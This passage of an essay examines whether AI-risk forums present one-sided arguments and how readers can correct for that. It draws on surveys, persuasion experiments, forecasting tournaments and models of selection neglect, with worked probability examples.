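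Another venue can serve as the standard, but the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of existential risk from AI get plenty of media coverage, while academics have rarely developed the critics' objections in detail. The same forum could therefore look one-sided compared with newspaper opinion pages but fairly typical compared with academic philosophy. One of the three media arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The coding rules above would not count this as a counterargument because it is about priorities, so the media may be less sceptical about the risk itself than they appear.

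Forum arguments could also be compared with newspaper readers' comments. The LessWrong user gabrielrecc used a language model to sort readers' comments on the *New York Times*'s coverage of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The theme with the most upvotes was alarm about existential risk. But the model assigned each comment to a single theme, and comments with fewer than two upvotes didn't count. People who comment on such a story are also probably more worried than other readers.

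The podcast is the only venue with a published count by side, so it is the easiest to use. In the invented example, risk arguments outnumber counterarguments on the forum by 2.3 to 1. On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions outnumber optimistic ones by 1.2 to 1, so the forum's ratio is about 1.9 times as high. But the podcast's host chooses his guests, and they may be no more representative of informed opinion than the forum's members. Later episodes also contained somewhat more pessimistic conclusions, so a fair comparison would use the same years for both venues.

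Comparing a forum with its own past avoids some of these problems. If researchers apply the same rules to random samples from 2021 and 2026, they can measure whether the forum has become more one-sided without deciding what a balanced forum would look like. Whichever standard they use, they should choose it before they see the counts, because with four measures and several possible standards, someone who chooses afterwards could make almost any forum look biased or fair.

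## Whether arguments explain the risk estimates of forum members

Suppose coders find that 70% of a forum's arguments favour high risk, and a survey finds that its members' risk estimates are far higher than those of most AI researchers. Persuasive-arguments theory would explain both findings, but they could also arise if members had adopted the estimates of people they admire, or if worried people had joined the forum and written down their reasons. The three explanations make different predictions about individual members.

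| | Argument exposure | Social comparison | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who stay | Rise early, level off, and move again when new arguments appear | Follow respected members, and move again when those people change their estimates | Don't change; they were worried when they joined |
| Silent readers | Shift as much as posters who read the same arguments | Shift less, if the motive is to impress others, since nobody sees their estimates | Don't change |
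| Newcomers | Shift most, because most arguments are new to them | Shift once they learn what others think, even if they read few arguments | Arrive with high estimates |
| People who leave | Keep roughly the estimate they had reached | Drift toward the estimates of their new circle | Had lower estimates than the others before they left |

People who leave a forum should provide the clearest evidence of whether arguments explain its members' estimates. Suppose a member who puts the risk at 30% quits the forum and takes a job among people who put it at 2%. If arguments persuaded her, she still knows them and should stay near 30% unless her new colleagues offer good counterarguments. If she had mainly been matching other members, her estimate should drop toward 2% even if she hears no counterarguments.

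The explanations can also work in sequence. Someone might read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, become worried and then join LessWrong. An argument would have changed her mind, but someone who studied only the forum would see a case of selection, because she was already worried when she joined.

No published study appears to have tracked members of these forums in this way. The available evidence comes from AI experts, a lecture audience, respondents to an online poll and paid forecasters.

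### Familiarity and concern

People who know the arguments for AI risk tend to be more worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew several terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The better the experts knew it, the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

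Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the survey measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so we can't tell which came first. Reading about instrumental convergence might make an expert worried, or an expert who is already worried might start reading about it. A friend in the effective altruism movement might also have introduced the expert to both the vocabulary and the worry. The correlation is also weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

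A few respondents could have produced most of the correlation. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. They rated their agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks at an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. If being a safety researcher also correlates at 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, those ten or so people would produce an overall correlation of about −0.2 between knowing about it and agreeing with the statement, even if familiarity made no difference among the rest. They chose a career in AI safety, so their answers could easily reflect selection.

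The audience at a Harvard lecture in March 2026 gives some idea of how much selection can raise a group's risk estimates. Soares presented the argument of his and Yudkowsky's book, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after. The 89 people who answered both surveys beforehand put the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 50.5% on average. That was 34 percentage points above the 16.2% average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The event raised the audience's average by only 6 points. The comparison with researchers is rough, because the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. Still, a forum that attracted a similar crowd would have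 very high estimates before its members had exchanged any arguments.

Attendees who had heard a lot about AI risk began with estimates no higher than those of attendees who had heard little. This may not count against the argument-exposure explanation, which predicts that people who know more of the arguments will be more worried. People probably go to such a lecture either because they know the subject or because they are worried, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most newcomers. That could hide a real relationship between exposure and concern in the wider population.

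### Moving to the Bay Area

A sceptical forecaster once remarked on the EA Forum that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk, and took this as a sign of social pressure. The remark is an anecdote. It gives no count of how many people moved or how far their estimates changed, and even if the pattern is real, it has several other explanations:

- They hear new arguments in conversation that nobody has written down.
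- They work near AI companies and learn about progress before the public does.
- They were already becoming more worried, and moved to take a job in AI safety.
- They lose touch with old friends who used to supply counterarguments.
- They moved during years when AI was improving quickly, and would have become more worried anywhere.
- People who moved and didn't change their minds went home, or nobody noticed them.

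A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who declined similar job offers, using estimates both groups gave before the offers. This would account for most of the selection, but it would not separate the effect of new arguments from the effects of inside information and social pressure.

### What one sitting does

Kestin and Soares asked attendees at Harvard how much they had heard or read about AI risk before that day. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience.

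| Had heard or read | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People shifted their estimates more when more of the arguments were new to them, much as the novelty explanation predicts. The result in the expert row comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it's weak evidence that experts moved the other way.

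All the groups began at about the same level, so the newcomers' estimates ended up higher than those of people who had read about the subject for years. This fits less well with the idea that the newcomers were only catching up on the arguments, which should have brought their estimates close to the others'. Perhaps the more experienced attendees also knew counterarguments that didn't come up that evening. Nobody surveyed the newcomers again, so it is also possible that their estimates fell back within a week.

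Social comparison could also have contributed to the recorded shift. Attendees answered the same question twice, about an hour apart, in a room with an eloquent speaker, and some may have felt that they were supposed to raise their estimates. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were unimpressed and left early, the recorded shift is too large.

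In an informal 2024 poll by AI Impacts, each participant estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial loss of power, read one argument presented without a speaker, and then estimated the probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between rises and falls about 6% or 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

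In the first round, which listed counterarguments under the arguments, estimates moved in the opposite direction. Seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided result, but the comparison between rounds was not randomized, since they were run separately with different people. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help show whether people had responded to the content of the counterarguments or just to their presence.

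Small effects could still matter to someone who reads a lot. Participants' average estimate began at 24%, and a rise to 25.3% is a change of about 0.07 in log-odds. If every argument had that effect and none overlapped, a forum reader at 5% would reach almost 10% after ten new risk arguments and 46% after forty. Real arguments overlap, so the true figures would be lower. They might be much lower, because two of the ten genuine arguments raised estimates less than the control, an irrelevant argument about AI making music. Some of the 1.3-point rise may therefore be noise, or a reaction to reading anything on the subject, and neither would add up over forty posts. The reversal also suggests that whether a reader sees replies could matter more than how many arguments she reads.

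Field's survey randomly assigned experts to read one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that did not discuss catastrophe. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to establish an effect, and reactions to the four readings were similar. Only 87 people reached this last part of the survey, so each reading had about 22 readers. A sample that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, far more than one short passage is likely to produce, so the result is compatible with either no effect or one large enough to matter.

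### Months of argument between opponents

If arguments drive risk estimates, the estimates of people with opposite views should converge after they exchange arguments for months. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI and pandemics, and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records on short-range questions.

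Specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The institute had offered money for persuading others, but its announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

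Critics thought the exchange had been too shallow. Some suspected that many superforecasters had hardly encountered the case for AI risk, and one participant noticed that discussion declined during the tournament. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

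The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median sceptic's estimate rose by 0.18 in log-odds, about two and a half times the average effect of a single argument in the AI Impacts poll. The gap between the two medians shrank by about 8%. Even that reduction overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave as their reason that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six clearly cited an argument, which was about how often other species had died out after humans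 appeared.

### Why opinions moved so little

Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain the difference in risk estimates well. When Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed participants at the end of the project, the two groups mostly agreed on the best arguments for each side. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out one exception. The concerned group's first argument for its own side was that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this out of their summary of the concerned case, although their own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

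The sceptics could repeat most of the arguments but didn't find them convincing. Persuasive-arguments theory allows for this, but it means that exposure to arguments isn't enough to persuade people, and that something outside the theory determines which arguments they accept. Rosenberg and colleagues think that differences in worldview were part of the reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Members of a forum that attracts people who enjoy long chains of reasoning might therefore respond strongly to arguments that superforecasters find unconvincing.

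Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned and sceptical groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A sceptic who expects the danger to come later could accept many arguments that AI is dangerous without changing her estimate of the risk by 2100.

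People with low estimates should also expect their estimates to change little. A consistent person's estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can't think she has more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, or her estimate would already be higher. Most reasonable people in her position should expect to finish an eight-week project with roughly the estimate they started with.

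Karger and colleagues think the tournament's results are less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing evidence by Bayes's rule. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were. If forum members make the same mistake, social comparison could pull their risk estimates toward what they believe is the norm, which would be higher than the group's actual average.

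Stubbornness of this kind is common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Yet evidence can change entrenched beliefs in some circumstances. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The AI used facts to address each person's own reasons, but no such facts are available about what AI will do in 2100.

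The failure to converge is strong evidence against the idea that any intelligent person who hears the case for AI risk will come to share forum members' estimates. It is weaker evidence against argument exposure as an explanation of newcomers' views. The institute recruited the sceptics for its second project from people who had stayed below 1% through four months of argument in the first, and it recruited the other side partly for their ability to defend concerned views. Someone who has just discovered LessWrong usually has neither a settled forecast nor a reputation that depends on one, and the newcomers at Harvard did shift their views.

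The project also produced a little evidence on social influence. Each group thought that a change of mind by its own peers would be one of the most informative future events about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new information. But a forum member who reasons like this will raise her estimate when respected members raise theirs, whether or not she has seen their arguments.

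### Events that move everyone

Differences between members' estimates from 2022 and 2026 will reflect four years of AI progress as well as the effects of the forum. That progress gave even people who had read no arguments good reason to revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that some of this progress surprised the tournament's participants. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had assigned a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

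Some news is about when powerful AI will arrive and not directly about how dangerous it will be. If a forecasting group announces that it now expects such AI two years sooner, a forum member who accepts the forecast may raise her risk estimate because there is less time to prepare, or she may leave it unchanged.

Events don't always raise risk estimates, as the three concerned participants who became more hopeful after GPT-4 show. The effects of events are also hard to separate from those of arguments, because most members learn of a new test result from a post that also explains what to conclude from it. A month with alarming news therefore also brings many new risk arguments. Asking members why they changed their minds helps a little, but they may not know, or they may cite new evidence rather than a change in their friends because it sounds more respectable.

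### A study that could decide

A better study would follow the same people for about two years, including new members, long-standing members, and readers who log in but never post. Every two months, they would all estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date. They would also guess the average member's estimate, which researchers need to detect social comparison.

Researchers would keep surveying people who leave, and pay them to answer, because a study that loses its leavers can't measure selection. With complete data, they could split any change in the forum's average into two parts:

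**change in average = (share who stay × their average change) + (share replaced × difference between newcomers and leavers)**

Suppose a forum of constant size begins the year with an average risk estimate of 20%. Over the year, the average among the 80% of members who stay rises from 22% to 24%. The other 20% of members, whose estimates average 12%, leave, and newcomers whose estimates average 34% replace them. The forum's average rises to 26%. Persuasion of any kind accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points of the increase, and turnover accounts for 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 points.

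With members' consent, the site's logs could record which posts each person opened. Coders who had already listed the forum's distinct arguments could estimate how many new ones each person had met on each side. The logs would still not show cause and effect, since someone who is becoming worried may look for worrying posts.

Randomly assigned reading lists would deal with that problem. One third of the participants would read risk arguments, one third counterarguments, and one third essays about the history of computing. To test social comparison, the researchers would also show half of each group the median estimate of AI researchers and the other half the median estimate of the forum's members, without any reasons. Both figures would be real, so the study wouldn't require deception. Events would affect all the groups equally, so any lasting difference between them would come from what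 they had read or seen.

On the same assumptions as for the two-session reading experiment, each list needs about 175 people, or 525 in all. Recruiting 700 would allow for a quarter of them to drop out. The researchers should compare people by the list they received, whether or not they finished it, because sceptics may abandon the risk arguments halfway through, and the people who finish would then be easier to persuade than the group that started. They should also ask for estimates again after a year to see whether the shifts last.

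The experiment would show how arguments affect people who join or read a forum now. It couldn't show why someone who has been a member for fifteen years first became worried, and that member's own account may be the only evidence left.

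## What a reader should infer from one-sided arguments

A newcomer who finds eight risk arguments and two counterarguments on a forum can't tell from that ratio whether the danger is large. True claims tend to attract more supporting arguments because there is more evidence to cite, but a false claim can have an equally lopsided ratio if many people promote it and few bother to answer. Suppose 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones have a ratio like this. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.33, which raises an estimate of 5% to 6.6%. The content of the arguments may justify a much larger change.

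### People who stop listening

In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) shared an argument from a blog post of the same name by the economist Philip Trammell about how a false claim can come to look well supported. Someone encounters an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, and hears a first round of arguments for it. How convincing they seem to her depends on their real strength plus a random error that averages zero. She drops out if they don't seem convincing enough. Otherwise, she explains her remaining objections and a believer answers with a second round. After several rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, because most of the doubters have left.

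The table shows what happens to 1,000 people when the case has five steps, 80% of listeners accept each step, and anyone who rejects a step leaves.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Of the 410 people who hear the whole case, 80% believe it. If all 1,000 had heard it all, only 328, about a third, would have accepted every step. Believers can also truthfully point out that each doubter left because of a step that 80% of its listeners accepted. Trammell finds this more disturbing than the agreement itself, because it makes believers feel very secure whether or not they are right.

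Agreement among people who have studied a view is only weak evidence for it. Compare this case with a better one in which 95% of listeners accept each step. Among people who reach the last step, 95% would believe the claim, up from 80%. Among randomly chosen people who had to hear everything, 77% would accept it, up from 33%. Finding a believer in the random group therefore supports the better case by a ratio of 2.4. The ratio is only 1.2 for a believer who chose to keep listening, so it takes five of them to provide as much evidence as one from the random group.

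According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with the classic case for AI risk by 2020. Trammell's model predicts that few sceptics will engage fully with an argument, whether it is good or bad. Garfinkel did study the case closely. He no longer finds the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still considers AI safety a high priority, so it would be hard to count him for either side.

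The Forecasting Research Institute's second project avoided part of the problem by having sceptics keep reading for weeks. But it chose people who had already resisted months of argument, which biased the sample in the opposite direction.

### What bad criticism shows

Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied to Noosphere89 that poor criticism can be informative. Raemon had held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk because the arguments were complicated, and a clever person might make a false one convincing. That changed over about four years, partly because Raemon read critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and they didn't seem to address the main points. Raemon has since come across critics who did address most of them, but they didn't persuade Raemon that the risk is small.

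Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but thought the filter was so strong and hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence. Trammell's model supports this view. A critic who left at the first step never heard the other four, so her reply will miss the main points even if her conclusion is correct.

Another user, 1a3orn, pointed out that a weak early step can protect the later ones from criticism. In the example, 472 doubters leave after accepting the first step, and they are the people best placed to criticize the later steps. If only 20% of listeners had accepted the first step, there would be only 118 such doubters, and 80% of those who reached the end would still believe. 1a3orn compares this with advance-fee scams, in which an implausible opening message drives sceptical people away early. An abrasive leader can have the same effect,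 since fewer people will read him closely enough to refute him. Belief systems that happen to work this way will meet less opposition and last longer, even if nobody intends it.

Noosphere89 adds that in fields where a few very able people make most of the progress, a small group may be right while nearly everyone else fails to follow the reasoning. From outside, that group looks much like one whose doubters have left.

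### The dispute over raw counts

Under Sempere's post, the commenter Sphor contrasted Bensinger's one hopeful list with MIRI's large output on the dangers. Bensinger objected that the number of times somebody argues for a view is no reason to discount it. To discount it, he argued, a reader needs "some background model of the arguers", or of whatever led them to argue. He gave the example of FHI, whose researchers wrote a lot about biosecurity and little about asteroids because they had looked at both and found asteroids less important. Discounting their biosecurity work because there was so much of it would penalize them for reporting their conclusions.

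Sphor answered that this missed Sempere's point about which arguments people discover and pass on. Bensinger replied that every widespread claim faces some selection. People presumably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but anyone can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. He thought that when both sides have argued about a question for decades, selection usually means that a reader must search for the missing arguments for a few more minutes, not that she must remain uncertain however good the arguments look.

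Sempere answered that nobody can simply ignore the filtering of evidence. A proof, an experimental result or a very compelling argument would still change his mind, but weak or fuzzy arguments would sway him much less.

Bensinger is right that a count of arguments can't justify a discount by itself. But Sempere also had a model of the process that produces the imbalance, in which people who doubt the case lose interest before developing their objections. So they mainly disagree about how much that process matters and whether a search for the missing objections can correct for it.

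Readers can find some of the missing arguments by searching. Barnett's list of reasons for optimism, for example, takes minutes to find. But he warns that he mostly states his points without justifying them at length, so readers learn little about why he believes them. Readers also can't find arguments that nobody has developed.

A reader also has to consider the sceptics' motives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, in response to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. Sempere thought sceptics lacked a motive to argue at length, but these three have one. Their business would also suffer if their critics were right, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't make those arguments wrong.

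### Evolution and creationism

The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that defends evolution, answers hundreds of creationist claims, so it contains very few arguments that creationism is true. A reader who discounted evolution because of this imbalance would become less confident in something true. Creationist websites are about as one-sided in the other direction. Someone who knew only the ratio of arguments on each site couldn't tell which to believe. This supports Bensinger's view of raw counts.

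The comparison gives less support to his claim that selection matters little. Creationists have had organisations, donors and publishing houses for decades, and a strong motive to make their best case, which readers can look up and judge. Evolution's lead has survived sustained opposition, so it is stronger evidence than the same lead would be for a claim that few people had tried to refute. AI risk is somewhere between the two, because a few sceptics now work continuously on their case but haven't done so for long.

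Readers can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on who runs the archive. In 2004, palaeontologists in Arctic Canada found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with some features of land animals, after searching rocks from the period when evolutionary theory implied such a creature should have lived. That prediction succeeded whether or not a creationist website mentions it. Forecasts about AI can provide similar evidence, although a correct forecast of how fast AI improves doesn't establish that AI will be dangerous.

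One of the forecasters Sempere quotes suggested also checking whether people move toward one side as they become better informed. This works fairly well for evolution, because medical and agricultural students learn about it while studying something else, so those who doubt it mostly continue their studies. The check is less useful for AI risk, because people who study it have usually chosen to and have therefore already passed through Trammell's filter.

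### Correcting for the filter

The reader who began at 5% and met eight risk arguments and two counterarguments, each with a weight of 0.2 in log-odds, ended at 15%. If the forum passes on 80% of the risk arguments that exist and 20% of the counterarguments, there are about 8 / 0.8 = 10 risk arguments in existence and 2 / 0.2 = 10 counterarguments. These cancel, and she should go back to 5%. In general:

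**corrected change in log-odds = 0.2 × (8 / share of risk arguments passed on − 2 / share of counterarguments passed on)**

| Risk arguments passed on | Counterarguments passed on | Arguments that exist, for and against | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 and 2 | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 10 and 2.5 | 19% |
| 80% | 40% | 10 and 5 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 10 and 10 | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 10 and 20 | 0.7% |

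If risk arguments and counterarguments are equally likely to reach the reader through the forum, risk arguments keep their four-to-one lead. If that likelihood is 80%, the reader's estimate rises, because most of the arguments she missed are also risk arguments. The lead disappears when a risk argument is exactly four times as likely to reach her as a counterargument. If the ratio is higher than four, her estimate should end up below 5%, even though most of what she read argued for high risk.

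Nobody has measured these rates for any of the forums, and the table shows how much depends on them. Researchers could start by asking people who don't read the forums, such as machine-learning engineers, for their reasons on both sides. They could then check how many of those reasons a typical member has encountered. If members had met 16 of 20 outside risk arguments and 4 of 20 outside counterarguments, the rates would be 80% and 20%, as in the example. This method would still miss arguments that nobody has thought of.

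Even if the reader knew the rates exactly, she would still be quite uncertain, because she has seen only two counterarguments. If each existing counterargument has a 20% chance of reaching her, and she had no idea beforehand how many there were, there could be anywhere from about 4 to almost 30. With ten risk arguments on the other side, her corrected estimate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

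The correction also assumes that the arguments she hasn't seen are as strong as the ones she has. It subtracts too much if members pass on the best counterarguments and drop the weak ones, and it may subtract too little if the missing arguments are difficult ones that would have taken somebody years to work out.

### Readers who forget the filter

Economists use the term "selection neglect" for treating a filtered sample as if it were unfiltered. Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein call people who do this "credulous Bayesians", because they revise their beliefs roughly correctly but don't allow enough for where their information came from. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) mentions Philippe Jehiel's work on the same mistake in investment. Earlier investors went ahead only with projects that looked promising, so someone who judges a typical new project by the returns on finished ones will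 expect too much.

Not everyone makes this mistake. *Mislearning from Censored Data* summarizes experiments by Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored selection completely or fully allowed for it. No sizeable group settled at any particular point between the two. If forum readers are similar, and the true rates are 80% and 20%, many who started at 5% will end at 15% and many others will stay at 5%. With equal numbers of each, the average in a survey would be 10%, which would look as if everyone had partly ignored selection, even though almost no one's estimate would be near 10%.

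The same paper suggests that people are most likely to neglect selection when nothing in the data reminds them of it, and that clear reminders should help. A forum's front page has no such reminder, since it can't list the posts that nobody wrote. *Data in context* (2021), which reviews research on human reasoning for use in factories, reports that people focus on what they know rather than what they don't, which can make them overconfident.

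A separate bias can make a one-sided set of weak arguments more persuasive than it should be. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker than it is. If *S* is the true strength of a piece of evidence, people behave as though it were

**k × S^β**

where *k* is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. The change from overreaction to underreaction comes at about the strength of a signal that is right 64% of the time, or a weight of 0.58 in log-odds. An argument with a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a signal that is right only 55% of the time, well inside the range where people overreact.

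With β at 0.75, a value chosen for illustration, the reader would treat a weight of 0.2 as 0.26. Her eight risk arguments and two counterarguments would then take her from 5% to 20% instead of 15%. Five arguments on each side would leave her at 5%, because the exaggeration would cancel out, so this bias shifts her estimate only when the arguments are unbalanced.

The experiments used abstract problems unfamiliar to the participants, and the paper says experience might bring people closer to the right answer. It also finds that people especially overvalue weak signals they see one at a time, so a reader who meets ten arguments together might overreact less than this calculation implies.

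### What a reader can do

Trammell's filter also applies when a reader tries to correct for one-sided arguments by looking for the best opposing case. A worried member who closes a sceptical essay after finding one bad argument stops before she has seen the rest of the case. She would do better to choose a few sceptical works in advance, preferably ones that other sceptics recommend, and read them to the end.

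Reading opposing opinions usually has some effect on a reader's views. In an online experiment with people recruited through Facebook, *Polarization on Social Media* found that participants generally moved toward the opposing opinions they were shown. It found weak evidence that people moved away from those opinions, and only when the disagreement was very large.

Whether seeing opposing evidence helps forum members may depend on how much they trust their critics. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes people who haven't met the other side's evidence from people who have come to distrust whoever presents it. Exposure to the evidence can fill the gap in what the first group knows, but it may deepen the second group's distrust. Raemon's loss of confidence in the critics could be an example of such distrust, or a fair judgement of poor work. The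 best way to tell would be to have someone with no stake in the question read the same replies.

The filter matters less when readers merge overlapping arguments and weigh the distinct ones by strength. Six hidden counterarguments with a weight of 0.2 each would cancel the reader's net change of 1.2, but it would take fifteen to cancel a single argument with a weight of 3. Strong evidence is also harder to collect for a false claim. If a claim is false, the chance that any given test or observation will favour it by a factor of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, but evidence that favours it by a factor of 1.2 could turn up as often as five times in six. A determined community can therefore gather many weak arguments for almost anything, so Sempere's policy of discounting weak arguments most heavily is sensible.

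Finally, a reader can keep the estimate that the arguments imply separate from her overall estimate, as Sempere recommends. If she gives a probability *c* to the arguments being a fair sample that she has weighed correctly, then

**overall estimate = c × estimate from the arguments + (1 − c) × estimate without them**

If her estimate is 15% with the arguments and 5% without them, and *c* is one half, she ends at 10%. If the arguments had taken her to 80%, she would end at about 43% with the same *c*, so a moderate worry about selection still leaves her estimate of the risk high when the arguments seem overwhelming.

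The formula also shows how much doubt a large discount requires. An employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, commenting on Sempere's post, said they found the arguments fairly persuasive but then marked everything down to about 5% because of worries like his. If the arguments implied 30% and the estimate without them was 1%, ending at 5% would mean giving the arguments only about a one-in-seven chance of being a reliable guide. Another commenter suspected that 5% often means "can't rule it out", and asked why people didn't choose one in a thousand instead. People who wrote down all three numbers behind their 5% could answer that question.

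Members who report a risk estimate would help other readers by saying whether it already allows for one-sided arguments. If a member says only that she puts the risk at 10%, readers have to guess. If she has made the allowance and they assume she hasn't, they will discount her figure a second time.
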